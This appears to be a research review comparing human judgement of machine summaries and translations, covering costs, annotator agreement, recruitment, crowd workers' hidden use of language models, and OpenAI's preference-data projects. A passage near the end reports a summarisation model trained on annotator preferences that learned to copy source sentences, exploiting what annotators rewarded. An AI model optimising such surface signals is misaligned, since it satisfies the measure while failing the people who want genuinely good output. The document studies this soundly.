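The 12-hour figure for a book comes from Wu and colleagues, who asked annotators to read popular books published in 2020 and found that they took slightly longer than that on average. Collecting 64,832 comparisons with a full reading for each would take about 780,000 hours and cost $19.5 million. The researchers avoided this for their training data by having annotators judge summaries of short passages, and then summaries of those summaries.

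For the final evaluation, though, two annotators read each of 40 books in full. That is at least 960 hours of reading, or $24,000 at $25 an hour, before they judged any summaries. Six models each produced three summaries of every book. If each annotator rated all 18, the reading still comes to at least 40 minutes per summary.

For translation, a longer source means more segments, and the annotator can judge each one separately. Suppose a report of 3,600 words, or about 4,800 tokens, has 60 segments of 60 words. At 2.6 minutes per pair, comparing two translations of the whole report takes about 2.6 hours and costs $65, but it produces 60 judgements at $1.08 each. Comparing two summaries of the report takes 21.5 minutes and costs $9 for a single judgement.

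So translation takes longer to judge per word of source text, even in this favourable case. Each translation judgement is still cheaper because it covers only a small part of the text. An annotator can't divide a summary judgement in the same way.

However, sixty judgements from one report provide less information than sixty from different texts. Freitag and colleagues simulated evaluations with a fixed budget of 900 segment ratings. The systems' scores were more accurate when annotators rated only three consecutive sentences per document and covered more documents. The same problem affects summaries when annotators judge several pairs after one reading. Wu and colleagues note that those comparisons are more closely correlated than comparisons from separate passages.

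### How many judgements to buy

The total cost depends on what the judgements are for. A project may need only a few hundred or a few thousand to compare finished systems. Freitag and colleagues estimated that 951 MQM ratings per system for English to German, and 3,720 for Chinese to English, would closely reproduce the ranking from their full data. At 49 seconds per rating and a specialist wage of $50 an hour, those ratings would cost about $650 and $2,500 per system, respectively.

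For news summaries, Shaib and colleagues concluded that 50 articles are enough to tell which of two systems people prefer. At the $3.25 they paid per article, one proofreader can judge three systems on 50 articles for about $163. This is hard to compare directly with the translation evaluation, which looks much more expensive, because the researchers had different goals. The translation researchers wanted to rank ten systems, many of them close in quality, while the summary researchers wanted only the winner of each pair. Shaib and colleagues also drew their smaller samples from the same 100 articles they used to check the result, which makes agreement more likely.

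The winner also depended on the question. On one set of news articles, the proofreaders preferred summaries by StableLM, an open model, to those by GPT-4 only 21% of the time overall, but 76% of the time when asked which summary best captured the main details. Anyone comparing systems for several uses may have to pay for judgements about each use.

Training a reward model takes many more judgements. In OpenAI's 2020 project, each doubling of the training data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so the next gain of that size would require another 64,832 pairs. At the prices in the budget table, these would cost $108,000 with one pair per reading, or between $49,000 and $63,000 with three. If the trend continued, the following 1.1 points would cost twice as much, because the dataset would already have doubled.

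In general, if C is the cost of the original set and g is the desired gain in percentage points, the extra cost is

C × (2^(g / 1.1) − 1)

If C is $108,000, a gain of 2.2 points costs $324,000 and a gain of 3.3 points costs $756,000. A lower price per pair reduces these costs, but each additional 1.1 points still costs twice as much as the previous 1.1. This trend comes from summaries of Reddit posts, and a reward model for translation might improve faster or more slowly.

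The formula also helps to choose between more pairs and more annotators per pair. Having three people judge every original pair instead of one would add $216,000. The same money could triple the number of pairs, which would raise accuracy by about 1.7 points if the trend held. Extra annotators would be the better choice only if their more reliable labels raised accuracy by more than that.

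## Do annotators agree less about summaries than about translations?

Published studies don't show that annotators agree less about summaries than about translations. Agreement on translations is often low, and several studies of summaries report higher figures. The evidence is better for a difference in why annotators disagree. Translation annotators often disagree because one of them missed an error, while summary annotators more often disagree about what is important. Even this difference can disappear when a project selects and trains its annotators carefully.

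### Agreement on summaries

Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement at several points in OpenAI's project. On pairs of summaries written by one small model, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 percentage points). The hired annotators they had trained agreed with them 77% of the time (±2 points), so the difference may be chance. Across the training data, annotators agreed with each other on 72% of pairs.

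Agreement depended heavily on which summaries people compared. The table adds a rough kappa to each figure, assuming that chance agreement is 50%.

| What the researchers compared | Raw agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two summaries by the same trained model | 65% | 0.30 |
| A model's summary and the reference | 80% | 0.60 |
| Pairs they had discussed with each other | 95% | 0.90 |

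The researchers could therefore resolve most of their disagreements by talking. A discussion can reveal a detail that one person overlooked or settle which detail matters more. It can also lead people to give in to a colleague, so the 95% doesn't measure independent judgements.

*SummEval* (2020) describes a large test that used ratings instead of choices. Three experts who had written academic work on summarisation rated 16 systems' summaries of 100 news articles, and five crowd workers also rated each summary. They gave marks from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency, consistency (whether the source supports every statement) and relevance (whether the summary includes the important content and little else). The crowd workers' alpha was 0.49, and the experts' was only 0.41. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 after they reviewed marks that differed from a colleague's by more than 2 points, during which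 they could see each other's marks. Some of this increase probably comes from corrected mistakes, and some from experts moving towards the average, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) calculated agreement for each quality separately in *Rating Roulette*, a study mainly of how consistently language models judge texts. The experts' alpha was 0.80 for consistency, 0.59 for fluency and 0.40 for relevance. The crowd workers' alphas were all between 0.48 and 0.51, so they agreed with each other on relevance more than the experts did. But the alpha between the two groups was at most 0.25 for every quality. The crowd workers apparently shared a standard that the experts didn't. The *SummEval* researchers suspect that crowd workers formed one overall impression of a summary and let it influence all four marks.

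Careful selection can produce much higher agreement. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared summaries written by people with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on sources ranging from Chinese web novels to EU laws. Candidate annotators first rated summaries of 20 sources that an expert had already judged. The researchers accepted only the 167 of 787 candidates whose ratings correlated with the expert's at 0.65 or more on every quality. They then checked agreement after every 20 samples, reminded annotators of the standard whenever alpha fell below 0.70, and excluded those whose ratings drifted from the rest.

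The final alphas were between 0.70 and 0.84. They cover only the annotators who remained, so they measure agreement after selection and monitoring rather than how much people agree when they start. The project had to test nearly five candidates for every one it accepted.

An overall choice can be hard to interpret even when annotators agree closely on separate qualities. In this study, annotators ranked the human summary above a given model's summary 66% to 90% of the time. They rated the human summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness to the source, but rated GPT and Claude 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence on the five-point scale. An annotator who cared mainly about smooth prose could have preferred a model's summary without misreading anything. If a project records only the overall choice, researchers can't tell that annotator from a careless one.

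### Agreement on translations

The students in the experiment by Kreutzer and colleagues agreed much less than OpenAI's annotators seem to have. Alpha was 0.24 for choices and 0.23 for ratings, and correcting for individual marking habits raised the ratings figure to 0.28. The researchers had selected pairs of translations that an automatic measure scored as clearly different, so the pairs weren't near-duplicates.

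Dropping students who contradicted themselves when they judged the same translations again raised agreement much more. Alpha reached 0.51 for the corrected ratings, with 8 of the 16 students left, and 0.39 for choices, with 5 of the 14 left. The researchers also tried keeping all the students and dropping up to 30% of the translations, starting with the most disputed, which gave 0.32 for ratings and 0.35 for choices. Both methods require a project to discard judgments it has already collected.

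WMT's older campaigns asked people to rank several translations of the same sentence. According to *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, the usual kappa for these rankings is around 0.3. When the paper's own raters compared machine translations with professional ones, agreement was lower than that in three of four conditions. The raters missed only 6 of the 168 items that the researchers had planted to catch inattentive people, so carelessness doesn't explain the low agreement. The researchers attribute it partly to the machine translations being good enough to be hard to tell from professional work, particularly one sentence at a time.

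Figures for literary translation are similar. In *What Level of Quality can Neural Machine Translation Attain on Literary Text?* (2018), kappa was 0.18 for a book by Rowling, 0.22 for one by Orwell and 0.38 for one by Salinger. Professional experience doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) reports a kappa of 0.33 among translators and 0.27 among other evaluators for English to German, but 0.24 in both groups for English to Russian.

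Having annotators mark each error, as MQM requires, does not reliably produce high agreement. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) gives a kappa of only 0.21 and 0.23 per segment for two earlier sets of English–German annotations. For the marked words in the same data, alpha was 0.46 and 0.50. The researchers' own two-round annotation project reached kappas of 0.26 to 0.54, depending on the languages. *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017) reports agreement of about 0.51 per sentence. It warns against comparing this with the 0.25 to 0.34 in earlier work, which measured agreement word by word.

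*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* compares the methods most directly. Professional translators who regularly use MQM judged the same translations in three ways, with three people for each item. The researchers then worked out which of the two translations each person had judged better, or whether they had judged them equal.

| Method | Alpha, Chinese to English | Alpha, English to German |
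|---|---|---|
| MQM, one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| MQM, two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| A choice between two translations, without marking errors | 0.24 | 0.24 |

These figures are low for experienced professionals, but the researchers deliberately made the task hard by pairing systems of similar quality, which developers struggle to tell apart. They suggest that marking errors side by side gave the best agreement because annotators who only pick the better output have to weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once.

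### Why the figures don't settle the question

At face value, annotators agree more about summaries. OpenAI's 72% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.44, while most kappas for ranking or choosing between translations are between 0.2 and 0.35. But much of the gap could come from ties, which OpenAI's researchers left out and the translation studies usually counted as an answer.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose two annotators agree 73% of the time when both choose a winner, so that kappa is 0.46 if neither may declare a tie. Now let each of them declare a tie on 30% of pairs, independently of the other, and choose each output equally often on the rest. They give the same answer on 44.8% of pairs:

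0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.73 = 0.448

Observed agreement is 44.8% and chance alone would produce 33.5%, so kappa is (0.448 − 0.335) / (1 − 0.335) = 0.17. The annotators' ability to tell a better text from a worse one hasn't changed. Real annotators probably declare ties on some of the same pairs, which would make the drop in agreement smaller.

The studies also used different kinds of annotators and comparisons. OpenAI hired and trained people for months of similar work, while Kreutzer and colleagues recruited students for one experiment. Some summary pairs compared a model's output with a reference, but the side-by-side translation study chose systems that were almost equally good. Many of the highest agreement figures for summaries come from a second round of annotation. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), for instance, alpha for summaries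 of product reviews rose from 0.70 in the first round to 0.86 in the second.

These studies don't show that judgements of either summaries or translations are generally more consistent. None of them had the same people judge both under the same rules, and agreement varies too much within each task. For summaries, alpha was 0.40 when the *SummEval* experts rated relevance, but 0.86 in the second round of the work on product reviews. For translations, kappa was 0.18 for the Rowling book, but 0.54 for English to Chinese in *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*.

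### Missed errors and disputed importance

Annotators may disagree about summaries and translations for different reasons, even if they disagree about both equally. For translation, the best evidence that annotators miss errors comes from *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), which asked professional translators to review finished MQM annotations and add, change or delete marks. Some translators received their own earlier work and others a colleague's, without being told whose it was.

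| Change, as a share of the errors first marked | Own work | A colleague's work |
|---|---|---|
| Added | 30% and 41% | 59% and 55% |
| Deleted | 11% and 10% | 25% and 21% |
| Altered | 8% and 6% | 13% and 12% |

In each cell, the first figure is for Chinese to English and the second for English to German. Translators who reviewed their own work added three to four times as many error marks as they deleted. They had apparently overlooked these errors the first time, since they counted them as errors once they noticed them.

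Annotators also agreed more after the second pass. Riley and colleagues measured how often two people put a pair of translations in the same order, counting ties. For English to German, this rose from about 57% to about 65% when both sets of annotations had been through a second pass. The study compared separate groups of people, so they can't have agreed simply by copying each other's marks.

Annotators also overlook errors that they have marked elsewhere. In the side-by-side study, when two translations shared a mistake, annotators using standard MQM marked it consistently in only 27% of cases for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. When they saw both translations together, the figures rose to 68% and 79%. Some of the inconsistency is about where an error begins and ends, but annotators are unlikely to change their minds about the same mistake that often.

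Missed errors explain only part of the disagreement. Translators deleted more than a fifth of their colleagues' marks, so they also disagree about what counts as an error. Raters of translations also disagree about importance. The students who rated translations for Kreutzer and colleagues found it hard to weigh different types of error, and to rate long sentences with a few essential mistakes.

For summaries, one test of the claim is whether people agree more about facts than about the choice of content. The evidence is mixed:

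| Study | Alpha for factual accuracy | Alpha for choice of content |
|---|---|---|
| *SummEval*, experts | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| *SummEval*, crowd workers | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Liu and colleagues, five datasets | 0.72 to 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.84 |

The expert ratings in *SummEval* fit the claim well, and the study of meeting summaries fits it less closely. In that study, annotators agreed least (0.68) about whether a summary suited the reader's level of knowledge. Liu and colleagues found the opposite in four of their five datasets, where annotators agreed more about informativeness than about faithfulness. This may be because their annotators had already shown that they shared an expert's view of what was informative.

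Tasks that involve only one of the two decisions give clearer results. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), annotators broke reference summaries into small facts and checked which of them appeared in each system's summary. Whoever wrote the reference had already decided what mattered, and alpha was about 0.75. In *Artemis* (2020), annotators chose which sentences belonged in a summary, and alpha was 0.46. For the shortest version, five annotators could each pick up to three sentences, and on average only 1.3 sentences per document were picked by three or more of them.

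Agreement scores can overstate even this kind of disagreement. *Gold Standard Online Debates Summaries and First Experiments Towards Automatic Summarization* (2017) reports an alpha of 0.27 for choosing sentences from online debates, but the researchers found that annotators had often picked different sentences with the same meaning.

Projects can also reduce disagreement about importance by defining what counts as important. In the work on product reviews, agreement on relevance rose in the second round, which the researchers attribute to guidelines that standardised how to judge importance. But someone has to write those guidelines, and annotators who follow them are partly reporting the writer's priorities. A second pass over a translation also takes time, but it doesn't change the standard that annotators apply.

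The narrower claim therefore plausibly describes what often happens, though it doesn't firmly separate the two tasks. No study here sorted disagreements in both tasks by cause.

### What disagreement costs

In OpenAI's project, a majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers were an imperfect standard themselves, which may partly explain why tripling the price gained only five percentage points.

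Suppose again that each pair has a right answer, which annotators and researchers find independently and equally often. At 72% agreement, each person is right with a probability p of about 0.83. A majority of three is right when at least two of them are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.92

On this simple model, taking the majority vote of three annotators cuts the error rate from 17% to 8%. A researcher is also right only 83% of the time, so the majority should agree with a researcher on about 78% of pairs, close to the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues measured.

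Buying one judgement on each of three pairs can still be better than buying three judgements on one pair. At 83% accuracy, a single judgement carries about 0.35 bits of information, so three pairs provide 1.04 bits, while the majority choice from three judgements on one pair provides about 0.61. This fits OpenAI's decision to collect only one judgement for most pairs. Where a pair has no right answer, extra judgements show how divided people are, but a majority label doesn't record that division.

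More data doesn't always make up for noise. Users of an online shop gave 148,000 star ratings to translated product titles, but attempts to improve the translation system with these ratings had disappointing results. Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that the ratings were too unreliable. They improved a different system with the students' ratings of only 800 translations. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) warn in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* that noise in users' feedback can prevent learning altogether.

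In the simple model, a choice provides 0.49 bits when agreement is 80% and 0.23 bits when it is 65%. That might be a reason to keep only pairs on which people agree, but the calculation treats all right answers as equally worth knowing. Gooding and Mansoor tested this approach on OpenAI's data by training four reward models on 2,000 pairs each. One model received the pairs with the highest agreement, another the pairs with the lowest, a third a mixture that matched the range of agreement in the full data, and the fourth a random selection.

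The model trained on the mixture was the most accurate on 1,267 other pairs, and the one trained on the most disputed pairs was clearly the worst. The researchers also compared the models' scores for news summaries with the *SummEval* experts' ratings. The table shows the correlation for the most accurate version of each model.

| Training pairs | Relevance | Coherence | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
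| Highest agreement | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Mixture | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Random selection | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.09 | −0.13 | 0.29 |

Training on the easiest pairs produced the best model for detecting unsupported statements, but a weaker one for judging whether a summary had the right content. Gooding and Mansoor warn that a reward model trained only on easy pairs may learn superficial signs of quality. In such pairs one summary is usually plainly worse, so they contain little information about the finer choices that make summaries hard to judge.

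The experiment is small, with one dataset and one model for each selection. The random selection and the mixture had much the same spread of agreement, yet their correlations for consistency were 0.69 and 0.35, so differences of that size may depend on which pairs happened to be in the set. The poor results for the most disputed pairs are more convincing, because the model for those pairs had the lowest correlation on all three qualities and on fluency.

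Sorting pairs by agreement requires several judgements of each pair. A project with one annotator per pair can use the annotators' stated confidence instead. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence choices were less useful for training the reward model than confident ones, but leaving them out made the model less accurate. Removing the annotators with the poorest agreement didn't improve the model either.

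## Who is able to judge, and how hard are they to find?

Many more people can judge an English summary of an English news article than can judge a translation from German, because the summary requires only one language. But a project that needs translation annotators can look for qualified professional translators. No profession trains people to judge summaries, so a project has to test readers to find careful ones. If the source is a court file or a medical paper, annotators for either task also need to know the subject, and suitable people are harder to find.

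### What the annotator has to know

A translation annotator has to notice small differences in meaning between two languages, as well as awkward phrasing in one of them. For *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) chose 13 professionals to judge translations from English into Russian. They looked for translators with a degree in linguistics or translation and substantial industry experience. Candidates then took a test in which they corrected translations, using the context and checking facts, and attended an interview. Annotators are easier to find when there is a profession to recruit from, but the researchers didn't rely on job titles alone.

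They also used a second group of in-house evaluators, native Russian speakers with advanced English (C1 on the European scale) who didn't need a degree or experience as translators. Both groups earned standard commercial translation rates for their region, and the professionals earned twice as much per hour. Because such rates exist, a project can estimate its wage bill before recruiting.

For summaries, the nearest professions are editing and proofreading. Shaib and colleagues hired proofreaders, but proofreaders don't normally decide which of two summaries is better. Dai and colleagues point out that "expert annotators" in summarisation research are usually people with experience in summarisation or language technology. They can classify a model's errors but may not know what the summary's readers need. Dai and colleagues want the real writers and readers of summaries to be more involved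 in annotation and in writing the guidelines. These could be almost anyone for news, but for notes on a medical consultation they are doctors or patients.

General reading skill isn't always enough to judge a summary. *Nyay-Darpan* (Bhattacharyya, Kashid and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that summarises consumer disputes in India. The paper's sample summary concerns a defective iPhone, and its list of legal issues begins with whether the buyer is a "consumer" of Apple. A layperson might take this for padding and prefer a summary without it, but a lawyer would know that a claim under consumer law can depend on the answer.

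### Crowd workers and hotel summaries

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, tested how well crowd workers check hotel highlights, which are very short promotional summaries that a language model writes from a hotel's description and reviews. Workers only had to mark any words that the description didn't support, and label them as contradicting it, taking something out of context or adding information. They didn't have to choose between summaries or decide what was important.

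The researchers recruited 124 workers through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and accepted only native English speakers from the UK or the US whose earlier work had an approval rate above 90%. They ran three pilot studies to test the guidelines, the mental effort and the time required, then ran separate campaigns for short and long descriptions.

Each worker judged eight highlights and two attention checks, and each of the 496 highlights received two judgements. One check paired the description of a hotel in Dubai with a highlight about views across the Hudson River to New Jersey. Everyone earned £8 an hour, plus a bonus of £4.60 an hour if they passed the checks. The total cost, including the pilots, was almost £800.

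Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks. Many also marked errors that weren't there. When experts at the company reviewed 60 of the marks, 20 for each type of error, they found no error in 32 of them. Only two of the other 28 were serious enough that a customer would probably demand compensation or the company's reputation would suffer.

False marks were more common for longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked information as an error when they couldn't quickly find it in the description, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function. Agreement between workers did not reveal this problem. Only 28% to 38% of the marks from one set of annotations overlapped with marks from the other, but the overlap was slightly higher for long descriptions than for short ones.

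Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that crowd workers aren't suitable for tasks with longer inputs and potentially subjective judgements. The study supports this for workers recruited in this way, but doesn't show how much of the problem came from length or subjectivity. Many workers must have been inattentive or misunderstood the task, because the claim that Dubai has a view of the Hudson River is neither subjective nor hard to check.

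Usable workers may be easier to find when the task asks for a simple choice instead of marked words. The researchers also used an earlier set of judgements, in which 30 people looked at each highlight and chose whether it contained an unsupported statement, a contradiction, both or neither. After they removed everyone who had failed a single attention check, 19 to 22 judgements per highlight remained, roughly two thirds. The two campaigns used different checks, so the task may not explain all of the difference.

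The project paid about 80 pence for each of its 992 judgements. Because so few workers passed, keeping only the judgements from the 30 or so who did would have raised the price to about £3.30 each.

### Screening a crowd

Stricter screening can find crowd workers who judge summaries consistently. *Needle in a Haystack* (2022) describes a two-step test for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Of 200 workers who met the platform's basic requirements, 12 (6%) qualified. On one task, those workers agreed with each other more than expert annotators did.

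This is evidence against ruling out crowd workers altogether, but at that rate a project that needed 100 annotators would have to test nearly 1,700 people. Liu and colleagues accepted about one candidate in five, but they used a different test, and fewer people pass a stricter one. Workers who pass such a test may also agree with each other partly because it selects people who think alike.

Despite these problems, crowd work remains attractive because it is fast. Dai and colleagues mention a dialogue summarisation project that collected 7,000 crowd annotations in one day. When the project used three students instead, 4,200 annotations took about ten days, which is about one seventeenth of the crowd's daily rate.

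### Translation needs experts too

Bilingual crowd workers cannot replace professional translators as judges when the translations are good. Freitag and colleagues had both groups rate the same news translations, some by machines and some by people, on a scale from 0 to 6. The professionals consistently ranked the human translations first.

| | Crowd workers | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
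| **English to German:** ranks of the three human translations, out of ten | 1, 2 and 5 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| **English to German:** gap between the highest and lowest average score | 0.46 | 1.84 |
| **Chinese to English:** ranks of the two human translations, out of ten | 2 and 7 | 1 and 2 |
| **Chinese to English:** gap between the highest and lowest average score | 0.28 | 0.45 |

The crowd workers gave all the translations similar scores, while the professionals saw larger differences. The crowd ranked one human translation into German fifth; linguists had deliberately reworded it as much as possible. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to rate. Three professionals rated each segment instead of one, which made their averages more stable but is unlikely to explain why their scores were so much further apart.

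A separate group of six professionals then judged the translations with MQM. Their ranking of the systems mostly matched that of the professionals who had given simple ratings, but differed considerably from the official results of WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. For Chinese to English, WMT ranked the one human translation it evaluated last of nine, while the MQM annotators ranked it second of ten. Many automatic metrics (programs that score translations) agreed with the MQM ranking more closely than WMT's human ratings did.

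Lack of expertise doesn't explain all of these results. WMT used crowd workers for Chinese to English, but they compared each machine translation with an English reference, so they didn't need to read the Chinese. For English to German, WMT used researchers and translators, and its results still had little in common with the MQM ranking. The finding about automatic metrics also assumes that MQM is correct. That assumption is reasonable because two separate groups of professionals using different methods largely agreed on the systems, though much less on individual segments.

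Popov and colleagues compared in-house evaluators with the annotators in WMT's 2024 campaign. Both groups used ESA, with almost the same protocol. In translations from English to Russian, WMT's annotators marked an average of 0.65 errors per segment, while the in-house evaluators marked 3.34. The in-house evaluators spent a median of about 2.5 minutes on each segment, compared with 34 seconds for WMT's annotators. The in-house scores separated eight translation systems into six distinguishable groups, while WMT's scores for the same material separated them into only two.

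Popov and colleagues argue that the choice of annotators may matter even more than the protocol. But the in-house evaluators also had more time and additional examples of errors in Russian, so the comparison can't show how much their skill contributed. The hotel study also shows that finding more errors doesn't prove better judgement.

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, partly answers that objection by comparing each group of judges with professional translators. The groups judged 600 translations from English to Russian, two for each source segment. The table shows how often each group marked the same errors as a professional and put the two translations in the same order.

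| Annotators | Professional's errors they also marked | Pairs they put in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Another professional translator | 47% | 75% |
| In-house evaluators, two translations side by side | 39% | 68% |
| In-house evaluators, one translation at a time | 32% | 65% |
| WMT annotators | 12% | 43% |

The WMT annotators' 43% may be so low because people who mark few errors often give two translations the same score. The in-house evaluators came much closer to the professionals, even though they weren't trained translators. Professionals also missed more than half of the errors that other professionals marked, so their judgements are an imperfect standard.

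For preference data, ranking the two translations correctly matters more than listing every error. The in-house evaluators scored 7 percentage points below the professionals at ranking when they saw both translations together. One round of judgements on 10,000 translated segments would cost about $6,500 with in-house evaluators and $48,900 with professionals. A project that only needs preferences could save a lot of money by hiring carefully screened bilingual people instead of translators, at least for a language pair with as many speakers as English and Russian.

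### Where suitable people are scarce

For specialised summaries, the difficulty is getting enough of the experts' time. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked lawyers, legal academics and law graduates to judge 150 summaries from each version of their system, using eight criteria. The experts gave only a yes or no on some criteria, such as whether the summary listed the right remedies, and a rating on others, such as whether the legal issues followed from the facts and claims.

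Because the evaluation took so much of the experts' time, the researchers collected only one round of judgements and couldn't calculate agreement, the usual evidence of reliability. They acknowledge this limitation. The experts were probably better judges than crowd workers would have been, but the results don't show whether a second lawyer would have given similar scores.

For translation, the language itself can make annotators scarce. *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (Nyalang and Debbarma, 2026) presents a system for a language with about 1.5 million speakers, mostly in the Indian state of Tripura. Three people rated 50 of the system's translations from English on scales from 1 to 5: a linguist with expertise in Kokborok, a native speaker who researches the language, and a native speaker without training.

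| Annotators compared | Kappa for meaning | Kappa for fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Linguist and researcher | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Linguist and untrained speaker | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Researcher and untrained speaker | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The untrained speaker's average for meaning was 3.64, close to the linguist's 3.76 and the researcher's 3.84, so the averages alone don't show the disagreement between annotators. Nyalang and Debbarma attribute the low kappas to different interpretations of the scale, which is common among annotators without training. The study used only 50 sentences and one untrained speaker, so it can't show how other native speakers would do. But it suggests that speaking both languages may not be enough, which would make a small group of possible annotators even smaller.

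Popov and colleagues note in *Beyond Prompts* that a multilingual translation project has to repeat much of its recruiting, screening and training for each direction of translation, since annotators should be native speakers of the target language. Ten languages have 90 possible directions, but a project that summarises texts in their original language needs only ten groups of annotators. Few translation projects cover every direction, but each added direction can require new annotators.

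Experts also cost more per hour. According to *Beyond Prompts*, the professional translators earned about twice as much per hour as the in-house evaluators, but its totals for cost and working time imply a ratio of about 3.5, or roughly $14 an hour compared with $4. The professionals also needed about 2.2 times as many hours for the same number of segments, so their judgements cost about 7.5 times as much.

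Someone judging a translation of an Indian court file needs to know the law and two languages, while someone judging a summary in the original language needs to know the law but only one language. For specialised texts like this, judges may well be harder to find for translation than for summarisation.

### Crowd workers who use language models

Even a project that finds suitable crowd workers can't be sure that they do the judging themselves. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise the abstracts of research papers. They used keystroke records and a program that recognises machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

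These people were writing summaries, not judging them, and Veselovsky and colleagues caution that the result may not apply to tasks less suited to language models. Workers may be less tempted to use a model to compare two summaries, since clicking on one takes less effort than writing one. But a worker who asks a model which summary is better and then clicks on its choice produces no text for a detector to examine.

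The harm done by crowd workers using language models depends on what the data is for. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) used a summarisation task from earlier research on how information gets lost when people summarise medical papers. Model-written summaries would have been useless for that research, however good they were. Preference data has the same problem if developers want to know what people like, because some of the answers would reflect a model's preferences instead.

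Dai and colleagues cite evidence that language models tend to favour their own writing and that of related models. Annotators who rely on a model could therefore make related models look better than they are. They could also make the data look more reliable than it is, since two people who copy answers from the same model will usually agree. If all three annotators for a pair did this, paying for the second and third would add little information.

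Attention checks may not catch workers who copy their answers from a language model. In the hotel study, Gemma 3 and o3-mini both passed the check that most people failed, so a worker who copied from either model could have earned the bonus. Yet Schmidtová and colleagues found that o3-mini missed many errors. They also found that the two sets of human annotations matched each other better than any model they tested matched the human annotations.

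*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes another way to detect copied answers. It builds on peer prediction, which scores workers by how much their answers reveal about other workers' answers to the same questions. The new version gives credit only for information a language model could not have supplied. In tests on real datasets, it detected low-effort cheating without knowing the right answers.

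The method can't yet reliably distinguish cheating from sensible use of a model. A worker who asks a model to explain a medical term before comparing two summaries may make a better choice. A project that bans all such help could lose some of its more careful annotators.

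## What does it take to run a collection project?

A collection project needs written instructions, suitable annotators, software that shows them the texts, and a way to catch bad work. A translation project can adapt an existing standard and hire people who already work with both languages. A summarisation project usually has to define a good summary and teach that definition to its annotators. If the judgements are for training a model, either project may also have to collect new ones as the model changes.

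### OpenAI's first attempt

OpenAI ran two projects on summaries of Reddit posts about a year apart, and the first went wrong. For that project, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) collected about 60,000 judgements through Scale AI, a company that supplies annotators. For each post, a freelancer chose the best of four summaries, so one reading of the post provided several comparisons. The instructions were very short: a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one contained information that wasn't in the post. The researchers also gave Scale about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves.

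Scale taught the task to a few trusted annotators and had them judge a large set of test items. It kept the items on which several annotators agreed, mixed them with the real work and removed freelancers who did badly on the test items. This mainly tested whether the freelancers agreed with the trusted annotators, not with the researchers.

Two of the researchers later judged a sample of the same items. With four summaries to choose from, two people guessing at random would agree 25% of the time.

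| Who chose | Same choice | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 |
| Two annotators | 46% | 0.28 |
| A researcher and an annotator | 38% | 0.17 |

The percentages come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives 46% for researchers and annotators, apparently from the wrong row of the table. The annotators seem to have agreed more with each other than with the researchers, perhaps because they shared a different standard. However, the 38% has a margin of 5 percentage points either way.

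The trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Annotators preferred these largely copied summaries to the references for 96% of the Reddit posts, and they preferred even a post's first three sentences to its reference 97% of the time.

Annotators favoured copied sentences partly because such sentences are usually true. Ziegler and colleagues found that 26 of 30 Reddit summaries by the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 of 30 by a model trained to imitate reference summaries. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The researchers also suspected that some annotators looked for copied text because it was a quick way to check a summary. They concluded that the annotators had not been judging the kind of quality the researchers had hoped to teach the model.

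The final test could not reveal this mismatch, because it used annotators from the same company with the same instructions. A high score showed that the model had learned to write summaries these annotators liked. The researchers found the problem by reading the summaries and measuring how much text the model had copied.

### The 2020 procedure

For the second project, Stiennon and colleagues first judged many pairs themselves. They hired a few annotators, discussed the cases on which they disagreed, and only then wrote instructions for a larger group. The instructions for Reddit posts explained the site's slang and included a worked example.

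The team recruited annotators through the freelance marketplace Upwork and two labelling companies, one of which was again Scale. New annotators did paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs of summaries, they immediately saw which one the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It paid annotators by the hour, regardless of how many pairs they finished.

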